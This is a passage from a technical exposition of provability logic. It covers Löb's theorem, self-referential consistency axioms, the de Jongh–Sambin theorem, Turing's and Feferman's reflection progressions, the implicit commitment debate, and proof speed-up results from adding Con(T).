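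Löb's theorem settles the question. T + S is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬S, and T can prove this equivalence. Con(T + S) is therefore equivalent to ◇S, which gives

T ⊢ S ↔ ◇S, and so T ⊢ ¬S ↔ □¬S.

The sentence ¬S is equivalent to its own provability, just like Henkin's sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves it.

The agent can discover this before adopting S, since T already proves that T + S is inconsistent. But if T is consistent, the agent can never prove that a new axiom would be safe. If T proved Con(T + A) for some sentence A, it would also prove Con(T), because adding an axiom cannot remove a contradiction, and a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

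Willard notes that the same problem affects many systems much weaker than PA, including every system that satisfies the derivability conditions. His own systems stay consistent with such an axiom because they do not assume that every pair of numbers has a product.

### The proof on graphs

In modal notation, the axiom is a sentence p with p ↔ ◇p. If this equivalence is true at every world of one of GL's finite graphs, then p is false at every world of that graph, by induction on rank.

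A world of rank 0 points to no worlds, so ◇p is false there, and so is p. Take a world w of rank n, and suppose that p is false at every world of lower rank. Every world that w points to has lower rank, so ◇p is false at w, and so is p.

The same argument works if the equivalence is true only at w and the worlds it points to. GL therefore proves

(p ↔ ◇p) ∧ □(p ↔ ◇p) → ¬p.

T proves S ↔ ◇S and, by condition 1, □(S ↔ ◇S). It follows again that T proves ¬S.

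The induction requires that the graph have no loops. If a graph consisted of one world with an arrow to itself, p ↔ ◇p would be true there whether p was true or false. Löb's axiom excludes such graphs, so S cannot be true simply because it supports itself.

### Four self-referential sentences

Marchal names the four basic self-referential sentences after logicians. Their effects differ sharply when an agent with a sound theory T adds them as axioms:

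| Informal version | Marchal's name | Condition on p | Solution | Result of adding p to a sound T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am unprovable" | Gödelian | p ↔ ¬□p | ◇⊤ | A sound theory that proves Con(T) |
| "I am refutable" | Kreiselian or Smullyanian | p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | A consistent theory with a false axiom |
| "I am consistent" | Rogerian | p ↔ ◇p | ⊥ | An inconsistent theory |
| "I am provable" | Löbian | p ↔ □p | ⊤ | The same theorems as before |

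In every row, □ means provability in T, the agent's theory before it adds p, so "I am unprovable" is a safe axiom. The enlarged theory proves the sentence immediately, but T still does not, so the sentence remains true.

If a sentence is equivalent to its own refutability, its negation is equivalent to its own unprovability, so their solutions, □⊥ and ◇⊤, are negations of each other. Likewise, the negation of a Rogerian sentence is Löbian, so their solutions are ⊥ and ⊤ respectively.

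### The de Jongh–Sambin theorem

The four solutions are instances of a general theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found independently in the mid-1970s. A formula A(p) is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p is inside the scope of a □. van Benthem states the theorem in *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* (2024), where he also credits Claudio Bernardi. For every such A(p), there is a formula H that does not contain p, uses no letters that are not already in A, and satisfies

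GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

A mechanical procedure finds H, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a stronger version for the case where p is the only letter in A. GL then proves that p ↔ A(p) holds and is provable if and only if p ↔ H holds and is provable.

The restriction to modalized formulas is necessary because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p. When p occurs only inside boxes, the truth value of A(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at worlds of lower rank. The values of p at rank 0 are therefore fixed, and they determine the values at rank 1, and so on. This proves that the solution is unique on the graphs.

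Finding H is also simple when A contains no letter except p. A world of rank n points to worlds of every lower rank, so the truth value of p depends only on rank. A formula □B is true at rank n if B is true at every rank below n, so as the rank increases, □B can change from true to false but never back. If none of the boxed parts of A changes between one rank and the next, none will change later. When A has k different boxed parts, the value of p is constant from rank k onwards, so checking ranks 0 to k is enough. H can then be written as a combination of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on.

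An agent might try to avoid the contradiction by weakening the axiom to "If T is consistent, it remains consistent when this axiom is added." The axiom p must satisfy p ↔ (◇⊤ → ◇p). At rank 0, ◇⊤ is false, so p is true. Every world of higher rank points to a world of rank 0, so ◇p is true there, and therefore so is p. The solution is ⊤. T already proves this axiom, so adopting it is safe but gains the agent nothing.

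The sentence "I am unprovable even in T + Con(T)" gives a less trivial result. Its condition is p ↔ ¬□(◇⊤ → p), which has two boxed parts because ◇⊤ abbreviates ¬□⊥. The ranks from 0 to 2 therefore settle the solution:

- At rank 0, every boxed formula is true, so p is false.
- A world of rank 1 points only to worlds of rank 0, where ◇⊤ is false and ◇⊤ → p is therefore true. The boxed formula is true, so p is false.
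- A world of rank 2 points to a world of rank 1, where ◇⊤ is true and p is false. The boxed formula is false, so p is true.

The solution is ◇◇⊤, or Con(T + Con(T)). So the Gödel sentence for T + Con(T) is equivalent to the consistency of that theory, just as the Gödel sentence for T is equivalent to Con(T).

The theorem also covers formulas with other letters. For example, the proof of Löb's theorem used a sentence S equivalent to □S → p, and the solution is □p → p. In Smullyan's story, the native's remark therefore amounts to the doctor's advice that the cure will work if the reasoner believes it will.

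De Jongh proved that solutions are unique before he had a general way to construct them. In *Speaking of provability logic*, Smorynski (2012) recalls de Jongh telling him in Amsterdam that de Jongh and Löb had proved uniqueness. Smorynski suggested that explicit solutions should follow from Beth's theorem, which states that anything a set of conditions determines uniquely can be defined explicitly. De Jongh replied that nobody had proved Beth's theorem for this logic, and Smorynski soon proved that explicit definitions exist.

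The de Jongh–Sambin theorem applies only to sentences built from □ and propositional logic. In 1936 Rosser used a sentence that also compares the positions of proofs in a list. It is equivalent to "I have a refutation, and no proof of me comes before it." A consistent T neither proves nor refutes this sentence, even if T is not Σ1-sound. Smorynski explains that ¬Con(T) does not define it, and that the usual facts about provability do not determine whether all such sentences are equivalent.

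### The disagreement between Franzén and Marchal

Marchal disputes the remark, on page 125 of Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem* (2005), that a system cannot even postulate its own consistency. On page 126, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *more gödel*, Franzén similarly writes that within the system "one cannot prove, or even truly postulate, the Gödel sentence of the system". He adds that this sentence is equivalent to the system's consistency.

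An agent can adopt any sentence as an axiom, so the claim is most plausible if "truly postulate" means adopting an axiom that is true. On this reading, Franzén is right. If a system U has its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, U proves that sentence in one line. But the sentence is true only if U does not prove it, so it is false. If U instead has Con(U) as an axiom, U proves its own consistency, so U is inconsistent and Con(U) is false.

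Marchal's counterexample, the predecessor axiom, doesn't contradict Franzén. Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom gives the system T + Con(T), and Con(T) does not assert that this new system is consistent.

On page 126, Franzén correctly treats the Gödel sentence as equivalent to consistency, so the passage does not support Marchal's view that he confused the Gödelian sentence with the Rogerian one. A self-including axiom also fits both descriptions. Let U be T + S, where S is equivalent to Con(T + S). The Gödel sentence of U is equivalent to Con(U), and therefore to S. So S is Gödelian relative to U and Rogerian relative to T, and T refutes it under either description.

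The disagreement is therefore about which theory "its own consistency" refers to. Marchal's objection would still be justified if the remark on page 125 meant that an agent cannot add Con(T) either, because an agent can add Con(T), and the new axiom is true whenever T is consistent.

On page 126, Franzén argues mainly against the idea that "going outside the system" is a general way to establish consistency. His example is PA with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, PA can refute it by checking a counterexample, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the theory is consistent. An agent that uses this theory can add an axiom stating that the theory is consistent, but the new axiom is true only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

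## Adding the consistency of the earlier system

An agent with theory T can add Con(T) as an axiom and move to the theory T1 = T + Con(T). This predecessor axiom concerns only T, so it avoids the circularity of the self-including axiom. If T is sound, it is also consistent, so Con(T) is true and T1 is sound as well. T1 also proves more than T, because a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel's second theorem applies to T1 as it did to T, because T1 is a computably listed theory containing PA. If T1 is consistent, it does not prove Con(T1). The agent now believes that its old theory is consistent, but it does not believe that its current theory is.

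### What the axiom adds

A consistent T cannot prove that it will never prove "1 + 1 = 3", but T1 can prove this about T. T refutes "1 + 1 = 3", so T would be inconsistent if it also proved that sentence, and T1 has the consistency of T as an axiom.

T1 can also rely on some of T's proofs without repeating them. If a consistent theory proves that a certain search never succeeds, then the search never succeeds. T1 can establish this about T, so it proves □p → p whenever p states that a search never succeeds. Colclough (2024) notes in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that, for PA, this limited trust is equivalent to Con(PA) over a weak theory. The new axiom also shortens the proofs of some theorems that T could already prove.

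However, a consistent T1 cannot prove the reflection schema for all halting claims. The sentence □⊥ is a halting claim, since it means that a search for a contradiction in T succeeds. Its instance of the schema is □□⊥ → □⊥. T1 proves ¬□⊥, so if it proved this instance, it would also prove ¬□□⊥, which means that T never proves its own inconsistency. But ¬□□⊥ is equivalent to Con(T1), because T1 is inconsistent exactly when T refutes the added axiom. A consistent T1 therefore cannot prove this instance.

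The agent could also add weaker axioms. Let IΣn be the part of PA that allows induction only for formulas up to complexity n. PA proves that each IΣn is consistent, but not that all of them are, which would amount to Con(PA). Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced the "slow" consistency statement that IΣn is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing function has a value at n. The function has a value at every n, but PA cannot prove this. Adding the statement to PA gives a theory strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, doubts its discoverers' claim that this theory is natural.

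### When the step leads to a contradiction

Adding Con(T) to T is safe if T is sound, but it is not always safe if T is only consistent. Let U be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent even though its added axiom is false. PA can prove that any proof from its own axioms is also a proof from the axioms of U, so U derives ¬Con(U) from ¬Con(PA). Adding Con(U) to U therefore produces an inconsistent theory.

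Yan Sheng, in *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*, explains how this is possible. U proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in U, but for each particular number, U also proves that it does not code such a proof. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. No contradiction follows, because a proof in U is finite and cannot use infinitely many of these results. The structures that satisfy the axioms of U contain elements other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these elements satisfies U's definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1.

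Suppose an agent with theory U now adopts Con(U). This sentence is true, but U proves its negation, so U + Con(U) is inconsistent. In general:

T + Con(T) is consistent if and only if T does not prove ¬Con(T).

Adding a sentence to T causes a contradiction exactly when T refutes that sentence, so T + Con(T) is consistent exactly when T does not prove ¬Con(T). Σ1-soundness is enough to guarantee this, since a Σ1-sound T never proves ¬Con(T), the false statement that a search for a contradiction in T halts.

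A consistent agent cannot prove in advance that this step is safe, just as it cannot for other new axioms. If T proves ¬Con(T), the step is unsafe, and the agent can eventually discover this by searching through T's theorems for the proof. The agent with theory U would find it within a few lines. If there is no such proof, the search never ends.

By contrast, adding the false sentence ¬Con(T) to a consistent T never causes a contradiction. T proves this, since ◇⊤ → ◇□⊥ is a theorem of GL. The corresponding formula for the true sentence Con(T), ◇⊤ → ◇◇⊤, fails at worlds of rank 1.

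The Oxford University Press blog post *The consistency of inconsistency claims* works through the example of U and suggests that if we believe a theory is consistent but are unsure whether it is true, it may be safer to add the claim that it is inconsistent. The post suggests that this might apply to scientific theories, many of which will turn out to be false. The advice is right if the only aim is to avoid contradiction. But if T is consistent, the added claim is false. The new theory also proves its own inconsistency, so the agent can never consistently adopt the true belief that this theory is consistent.

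### Theories that survive several steps

U becomes inconsistent the first time the agent adopts U's consistency as an axiom. Some other consistent theories become inconsistent only after several such steps. Let □ mean provability in PA, and let □^m⊥ be ⊥ preceded by m boxes. If PA is sound, the theory PA + □^m⊥, which is U when m = 1, stays consistent through m − 1 successive adoptions and becomes inconsistent at the m-th.

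The formulas involved contain no propositional letters, so their truth at a world depends only on the world's rank. By Solovay's theorem, PA proves such a formula exactly when it is true at every rank. So if A is such a formula, PA + A is consistent exactly when A is true at some rank.

The sentence ◇A expresses the consistency of PA + A, and it is true at every rank above the lowest rank where A is true. Adding this sentence to PA + A therefore removes the lowest rank at which all the axioms hold and leaves the others. The formula □^m⊥ is true at the m ranks from 0 to m − 1, and each such addition removes one of them.

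For m = 3, the steps are:

| Theory | Axiom added to the previous theory | Equivalent in PA to | Ranks where all the axioms hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | □□□⊥, added to PA | □□□⊥ | 0, 1, 2 |
| S1 | Con(S0) | ◇⊤ | 1, 2 |
| S2 | Con(S1) | ◇◇⊤ | 2 |
| S3 | Con(S2) | ◇◇◇⊤ | none |

Con(S0) is ◇□□□⊥. It is true at every world of rank 1 or more, because each one points to a world of rank 0, where □□□⊥ is true. Adding Con(S0) to S0 therefore leaves ranks 1 and 2. Con(S1) is true at worlds that point to a world of rank 1 or 2, which are the worlds of rank 2 or more, so adding it to S1 leaves only rank 2. Con(S2) is true at worlds that point to a world of rank 2, which are the worlds of rank 3 or more. It is equivalent to ◇◇◇⊤, the negation of the original axiom □□□⊥, so S3 is inconsistent.

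All three consistency axioms are true, since S0, S1 and S2 are consistent. The only false axiom is □□□⊥, which was there from the beginning. An agent could therefore add an axiom asserting its current system's consistency a million times without contradiction and still become inconsistent the next time.

The example also shows that Σ1-soundness is not necessary for a single step to be safe. S0 proves the false halting claim □□□⊥, yet S0 + Con(S0) is consistent. But Σ1-soundness guarantees that every later step is safe too. Suppose T is Σ1-sound and T1 proves a halting claim h. Then T proves "¬Con(T) or h", which amounts to claiming that at least one of two searches halts. This claim is true because T is Σ1-sound, and the search for a contradiction in T does not halt, so h is true. T1 is therefore Σ1-sound, and the same argument applies to the next theory.

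### Turing's ordinal logics

An agent with a sound theory can keep adding consistency statements, with T2 = T1 + Con(T1), T3 = T2 + Con(T2) and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing studied sequences like this that continue beyond all the finite stages. The later stages are numbered by *ordinals*, which extend counting past the natural numbers. At the first infinite ordinal, ω, the theory Tω has all the axioms of T, T1, T2 and so on. The next theory, Tω+1, adds Con(Tω).

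To write Con(Tω) as a definite sentence of arithmetic, we have to describe the axioms of Tω, for example by giving a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, but T may be unable to prove that they do, and the corresponding consistency statements can then differ in strength. Walsh explains that Tω+1 is therefore a definite theory only once we choose a notation for the ordinals, a computable way of representing the stages.

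Turing proved that this choice can have a dramatic effect. Let φ be any true sentence of the form "this search never succeeds". There is then a notation for ω + 1 such that the theory at that stage proves φ. The notation can be constructed as follows:

1. Write a program that names a stage for each number n. If the search has not succeeded within n steps, the program names stage n. Otherwise, it names the stage ω + 1 that this very program is being used to define. Kleene's theorem allows the program to refer to itself in this way.
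2. Let W be the theory that collects the axioms of all the stages the program names. The theory at stage ω + 1 is W + Con(W).
3. If the search succeeded, W would include W + Con(W). It would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. T can carry out this reasoning.
4. T therefore proves Con(W) → φ, so W + Con(W) proves φ.
5. Since φ is in fact true, the program names the stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and W has exactly the axioms of Tω.

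This proof of φ doesn't use the earlier axioms Con(T), Con(T1) and so on. It depends on Con(W), and the agent must know that φ is true to know that W is just an unusual description of Tω. Accepting Con(Tω) under the ordinary description gives it no reason to accept Con(W).

Turing recognised this and called the theorem "of no value". He observed that one could use it to prove Fermat's last theorem, if true, but only by assuming Fermat's theorem in the choice of notation. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) adds that no single notation can work for every φ. If one did, a program could list the axioms of a consistent theory that proved every true sentence of this form.

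### Feferman's progressions

Turing also considered adding the whole reflection schema for the current theory at each stage. He conjectured that every true sentence of arithmetic could be proved in this way, given a suitable notation. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture, but he showed that it becomes true if each stage adds the stronger principle of *uniform reflection*:

∀x (□p(x) → p(x)), for each formula p(x).

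Here □p(x) means that the current theory proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into p. If an agent can prove that its old theory proves each of p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on, uniform reflection lets it conclude that p holds of every number. The ordinary schema applies to only one sentence at a time.

Uniform reflection is also riskier than Con(T). Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, mentions a theory with a new predicate P, the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and an axiom stating that P fails for some number. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, this theory is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms about particular numbers. It stays consistent when its consistency statement is added. But the theory can prove that it proves every instance P(n), so adding uniform reflection makes it prove that P holds of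 every number, which contradicts the last axiom.

Feferman's proof, like Turing's, relies on unusual descriptions of the axioms. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how long the progression has to be. A Π_k sentence begins with k alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all". Any true Π_{2n+1} sentence can be proved from PA by repeating uniform reflection along a suitable computable ordering of length ω^n + 1. Length ω^n is not always enough, even for true Π_{2n} sentences. For the kind of notation that Turing and Feferman used, Pakhomov and colleagues give an upper bound of ω^{n+1} + 1, which for n = 0 is ω + 1, the length in Turing's theorem.

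Turing had considered measuring the depth of a theorem by the number of stages needed to prove it, but these results show that the number depends on the notation. Feferman also proved that there is a single sequence of notations along which uniform reflection eventually proves every truth of arithmetic. But according to Walsh, identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

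The ordinary notations logicians use do give informative results. Lev Beklemishev measured a theory by how many times one must add a consistency statement to a certain weak arithmetic to obtain all the theory's theorems of the form "this search never succeeds". For PA this number is ε0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For PA + Con(PA) it is ε0 × 2, so one step from PA corresponds to another ε0 steps from the weak theory. These results require a natural notation, and nobody has found a convincing mathematical definition of "natural".

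### Whether accepting T commits the agent to Con(T)

A consistent T does not prove Con(T), so the agent's reason for adopting Con(T) must come from somewhere else. Feferman answered, in a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, that the acceptability of the stronger systems is "implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". The philosopher Walter Dean named this view the *implicit commitment thesis*. *Reflecting on believability* distinguishes a strong reading, on which anyone who accepts T is obliged to accept the further statements, from a weak one, on which they are only entitled to.

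Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive a commitment to uniform reflection from two principles:

- *Invariance*: if a weak theory can prove that an efficient procedure turns every proof in T into a proof in T′ of the same sentence, then the commitments of T are included in those of T′.
- *Reflection*: if a weak theory proves that p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then accepting T commits one to "p holds of every number".

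For each formula p, a new theory T′ adds to T all sentences of the form "if n codes a proof in T of p(k), then p(k)", for particular numbers n and k. T already proves each of these sentences, because if n codes such a proof, T proves p(k), and if it doesn't, T can show this by calculation. Invariance therefore implies that T′ has no commitments that T lacks. But the new sentences are axioms of T′, so Reflection generalises them to all n and k, which gives uniform reflection for p. Taking p(k) to be 0 = 1 gives Con(T).

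This explains what the commitment would be, but someone who doubts the thesis can reject the Reflection principle. A consistent T can already prove of each particular number that it does not code a contradiction, but T cannot prove that no number does. Reflection makes a closely related generalisation, from a list of axioms about particular numbers to a claim about all numbers.

Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) argues instead from mathematical certainty, meaning the absence of mathematical reasons for doubt. Brauer assumes that any reason to doubt a consequence of some axioms is also a reason to doubt the axioms. To doubt □p → p, one would need a plausible scenario in which the axioms of T prove p but p is false. At least one axiom would then be false too, so someone certain of the axioms has no reason for this doubt. They are therefore in a position to be certain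 of □p → p, and so of Con(T).

The argument requires that the believer can recognise the description of the axioms as describing what they accept. This excludes the odd descriptions in Turing's theorem. It also excludes theories with doubtful axioms, such as U or PA with Goldbach's conjecture added. Brauer doubts that his argument extends to justified beliefs that fall short of certainty. A similar argument would imply that nobody can be justified in believing an inconsistent theory, which is true only if the standard for justification is very demanding. For less certain theories, he considers the suggestion that mathematical inquiry presupposes consistency and so gives us a default entitlement to believe in it, but he regards entitlement as weaker than justification.

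### Dean's objection and the replies

In a paper published online in 2014, Dean argued that some coherent positions justify a theory without justifying anything beyond its theorems. He calls such theories *epistemically stable*. One of his examples is William Tait's account of finitism, which identifies finitist mathematics with the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic. Another is Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA proves exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Someone who accepts PA for Isaacson's reason may still believe Con(PA), but they need a different reason, because recognising its truth involves concepts such as provability.

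Brauer replies that the finitist never accepts primitive recursive arithmetic as a whole. On Tait's account, the finitist can accept each of its axioms but has no general concept of a function, and so cannot formulate the rule that generates them all. The finitist therefore does not recognise any description of the theory as describing what they accept, so Brauer's version of the thesis does not apply.

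Brauer concedes more to Isaacson. He agrees that a creature that understood numbers well enough to accept PA but lacked the concept of proof would have no commitment to Con(PA), so he restricts the thesis to believers who have this concept. The restriction makes the thesis more plausible for people, but it also commits him to the view that the reason for accepting Con(PA) is not contained in the arithmetic alone.

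Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza proposed a different compromise in 2019. On their view, accepting T always commits one to a basic theory of truth for the sentences of T, which they call its *semantic core*. Any further commitments depend on one's reasons for accepting T. Colclough explains why this makes the thesis compatible with a weaker form of stability, which excludes only new commitments in the language of T. The semantic core is stated in a larger language and proves no new sentences in the original one. This does not help an agent that wants to add Con(T), because Con(T) is a sentence of arithmetic that T does not prove, so the semantic core does not prove it either.

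U presents a different problem. Under the thesis that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to its consistency, anyone who accepts U is committed to a contradiction. Dean avoided this by limiting the thesis to ω-consistent theories. Halbach rejects such restrictions because a believer must be able to tell whether their theory satisfies them, so he applies the thesis to U as well. He also discusses what he calls the overthinking objection, that under the thesis we may be barred from accepting a reasonable theory because repeated reflection on it leads to a contradiction. This can happen late, as with S0, which becomes inconsistent only when the agent adopts its third consistency axiom. If the thesis is right, one must check the consistency of the whole progression, not just the initial theory.

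In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Heck (2025) finds a range of arguments for the implicit commitment thesis unconvincing, and suggests treating proofs of soundness as explanations of why reflection principles are true rather than as attempts to justify them. The usual proof introduces a truth predicate, shows that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, and concludes by induction that every theorem is true. An agent that accepts this proof has a reason to believe Con(T), but it must first accept principles about truth that go beyond T.

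## How much shorter proofs become after a new axiom

An agent that adopts Con(T) as an axiom gets much shorter proofs of some theorems that T already proves. This makes no difference to the idealised agent, but it helps an agent with limited time, which can use only the proofs it finds. No computable function bounds how much Con(T) can shorten proofs, but the same is usually true of the false axiom ¬Con(T).

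### Symbols and lines

The *size* of a proof is the number of symbols in it. We can also measure a proof by its number of lines. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, points out that a proof has at least as many symbols as lines, but that a few lines may contain enormous formulas. This makes it hard to estimate size from the number of lines. Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, give a reasonable bound for logic without function symbols, but find the problem much more complicated when the language includes them.

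A program can decide whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string of that size, since there are only finitely many. This method fails when length is counted in lines, because infinitely many proofs have just one line. In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss mentions his result that, for one version of Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus, no program can decide whether a sentence has a proof of k lines.

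Line counts also depend heavily on the choice of axioms. William Craig's method lets us replace the axioms of PA with all sentences of the form "p and n = n", where n is the code of a proof of p in PA. A program can recognise these axioms, and they have the same consequences as the originals, but every theorem now has a proof of a few lines. The proofs don't get much shorter in symbols, because writing the number n takes about as much space as the proof it encodes. To rule this out, logicians who count lines usually require a *schematic* system, which has finitely many templates for axioms and rules, such as modus ponens and the induction schema. Symbol counts depend less on the choice of system. According to Pudlák, proof sizes in the most common systems differ at most polynomially, so a fixed power of a proof's size in one system bounds the size needed in another.

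How much an agent gains from a shorter proof depends on how fast it can search for proofs. Trying every string takes time exponential in the length of the proof. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel thought it possible that a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols in time proportional to n or n². Buss (2021) reproduces the letter in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* and argues against this possibility, on the premise that mathematical discovery is inherently difficult for both people and machines.

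### What Gödel announced and Buss proved

In 1936 Gödel published a short paper comparing the lengths of proofs in PA and in higher-order arithmetics. Second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed, without ever giving a proof, that no computable function bounds how much each step up can shorten proofs. In other words, for every computable function f, some theorem of the lower system has a proof of k lines in the higher system but no proof of f(k) or fewer lines in the lower one.

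Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the claim for symbols. Lines were harder. In 1973 Rohit Parikh obtained a special case from a theorem about a version of PA, here called PA\*, that treats addition and multiplication as relations instead of functions:

If there is a fixed k such that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof of at most k lines in PA\*, then PA\* proves that A(n) holds for every n.

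Buss explains the argument in terms of proof skeletons, which record the rule that produces each line of a proof and the earlier lines that the rule uses. Only finitely many skeletons have k lines or fewer. For each skeleton, a formula that uses addition but not multiplication describes the numbers n for which the skeleton can yield a proof of A(n). Arithmetic with addition alone settles every sentence in its language, so PA\* can prove that every n has a proof of A(n) with one of these skeletons. The formulas in these proofs have bounded complexity, and PA\* can prove that such proofs have only true conclusions. PA\* therefore proves that A(n) holds for every n.

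Let A(n) be Con_PA\*(n), the sentence that no PA\* proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA\*), so it can derive each of these sentences in the same small number of lines. If PA\* could prove each of them within some fixed number of lines, it would prove Con(PA\*), which a consistent PA\* cannot do. The same argument shows that adding Con(PA\*) to PA\* as an axiom gives unbounded speed-up in lines.

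Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he calls the "first publicly known proof" of Gödel's claim for the usual formulation, with addition and multiplication as functions. He showed that, for some fixed k, there is a set of theorems that can each be proved in at most k lines in the higher system, but whose shortest proofs in the lower system have no upper limit on their number of lines. This is stronger than Gödel's claim, which only requires some theorems to need more than f(k) lines in the lower system. In the later talk, Buss remarks that the sentences Con_T(n) do not seem to work here. The 1994 proof instead uses sentences whose meaning is that they have no short proof in the lower system. Buss also gave a second proof without self-reference, loosely based on a method of Richard Statman's.

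### The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that moving to a higher order is unnecessary, because a single new axiom is enough. Let C be Con(T), and measure length in symbols. For this axiom, the theorem is:

If T is consistent, then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a shortest proof in T longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T + C.

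The proof uses the fact that no program can decide which sentences T + ¬C proves. T + ¬C is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. If a program could decide its theorems, there would be a formula D(x) such that PA proves D(m) if T + ¬C proves the sentence with code m, and proves ¬D(m) otherwise. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence j that is equivalent to ¬D(code of j). If T + ¬C proves j, it also proves D(code of j) and therefore ¬j, which contradicts its consistency. If T + ¬C does not prove j, then PA proves ¬D(code of j), so T + ¬C proves j, which is again a contradiction.

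Now suppose, contrary to the theorem, that some computable f does bound the lengths. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(0), …, f(n). A program could then do the following for any sentence ψ:

1. Write out the obvious proof of "C or ψ" in T + C, which derives the disjunction from the axiom C. Let n be its length.
2. Compute f(n).
3. Check every string of at most f(n) symbols to see whether it is a proof of "C or ψ" in T.
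4. Answer "yes" if one of them is, and "no" otherwise.

This program would decide whether T + ¬C proves ψ. If it outputs "yes", T proves "C or ψ", so T + ¬C proves ψ. Conversely, if T + ¬C proves ψ, then T proves ¬C → ψ, which is equivalent to "C or ψ". The shortest proof of "C or ψ" in T + C has at most n symbols, so by assumption T has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, and the program finds it. But no such program exists, so f does not bound the proof lengths.

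This argument does not identify a theorem with a long proof, but we can construct one with the diagonal lemma. Let k be the sentence "T has no proof of 'C or k' with f(n) symbols or fewer", where n is again the length of the obvious proof in T + C. If T had such a proof, a calculation in T would verify it and so refute k. T would then prove C, which is impossible if T is consistent. Every proof of "C or k" in T therefore has more than f(n) symbols. Such a proof exists, because a check of every string of up to f(n) symbols can be written out in T as a proof of k, and "C or k" follows.

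A similar result holds when proof length is counted in lines. Pudlák states a theorem of Statman's, improved by Buss, for any T with finitely many axiom schemas and any sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. When that sentence is added to T as an axiom, there is an infinite set of sentences that can each be proved within some fixed number of lines, but no fixed number is enough for all of them in T alone.

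The agent also cannot tell from a proof in T + C whether T alone could have proved the same sentence. No program can decide this in general, because deciding whether T proves "C or ψ" amounts to deciding whether T + ¬C proves ψ.

### Speed-up from a false axiom

The proof works for any new axiom a, true or false, provided that no program can decide the theorems of T + ¬a. For example, let a be ¬Con(T), which is false if T is consistent. Then T + ¬a is equivalent to T + Con(T). If this theory is consistent, the same diagonal argument shows that no program can decide its theorems, so the false axiom ¬Con(T) also gives speed-up beyond every computable function.

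The theorems that become easy have the form C → ψ. For example, T proves C → ¬□C by formalising the second incompleteness theorem. An agent that believes ¬C doesn't need that argument, since C → ψ follows immediately from ¬C for any ψ.

Therefore, if an agent adopts Con(T) and then finds its old theorems easier to prove, this is not evidence that T is consistent. The agent also cannot detect a false axiom by checking the shortened proofs against longer ones in T, because the theorems are all provable in T and every check succeeds. For example, if set theory is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on a line, so adding either the hypothesis or its negation gives unbounded speed-up.

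An axiom shortens proofs the most when it makes the theory inconsistent. If T proves its own inconsistency, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does, then T + Con(T) is inconsistent and proves every sentence by deriving a contradiction and adding a line or two.

Con(T) and ¬Con(T) do differ in which theorems they shorten. Let π be a sentence stating that a certain search never succeeds, and suppose T + ¬C has a proof of π. We can turn it into a proof in T:

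1. T proves ¬π → C, with a proof not much longer than the original.
2. If a search succeeds, a proof can record the successful computation, and T can establish this in general. Since ¬π states that the search succeeds, T proves ¬π → □¬π.
3. T can verify the proof from step 1, so it proves □(¬π → C). With step 2, this gives ¬π → □C.
4. T proves □C → ¬C, by the formalised second incompleteness theorem. It therefore proves ¬π → ¬C.
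5. Steps 1 and 4 together imply π.

In an ordinary proof system, this increases the length at most polynomially. So ¬C cannot shorten proofs of these sentences by more than a polynomial amount, but C can shorten them far more. The sentence k above is one of these sentences, since it states that a search through finitely many strings finds nothing. A proof of k in T + C can avoid the search by showing that if T had the proof that k rules out, T would prove C and so be inconsistent.

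Even this kind of speed-up does not show that an axiom is true. The axiom "T is consistent, but T + Con(T) is not" implies Con(T), so adding it to T shortens proofs at least as much as adding Con(T) does, except for the few steps needed to derive Con(T). But if T is sound, the axiom is false, even though adding it causes no contradiction.

### Whether the shortened theorems matter

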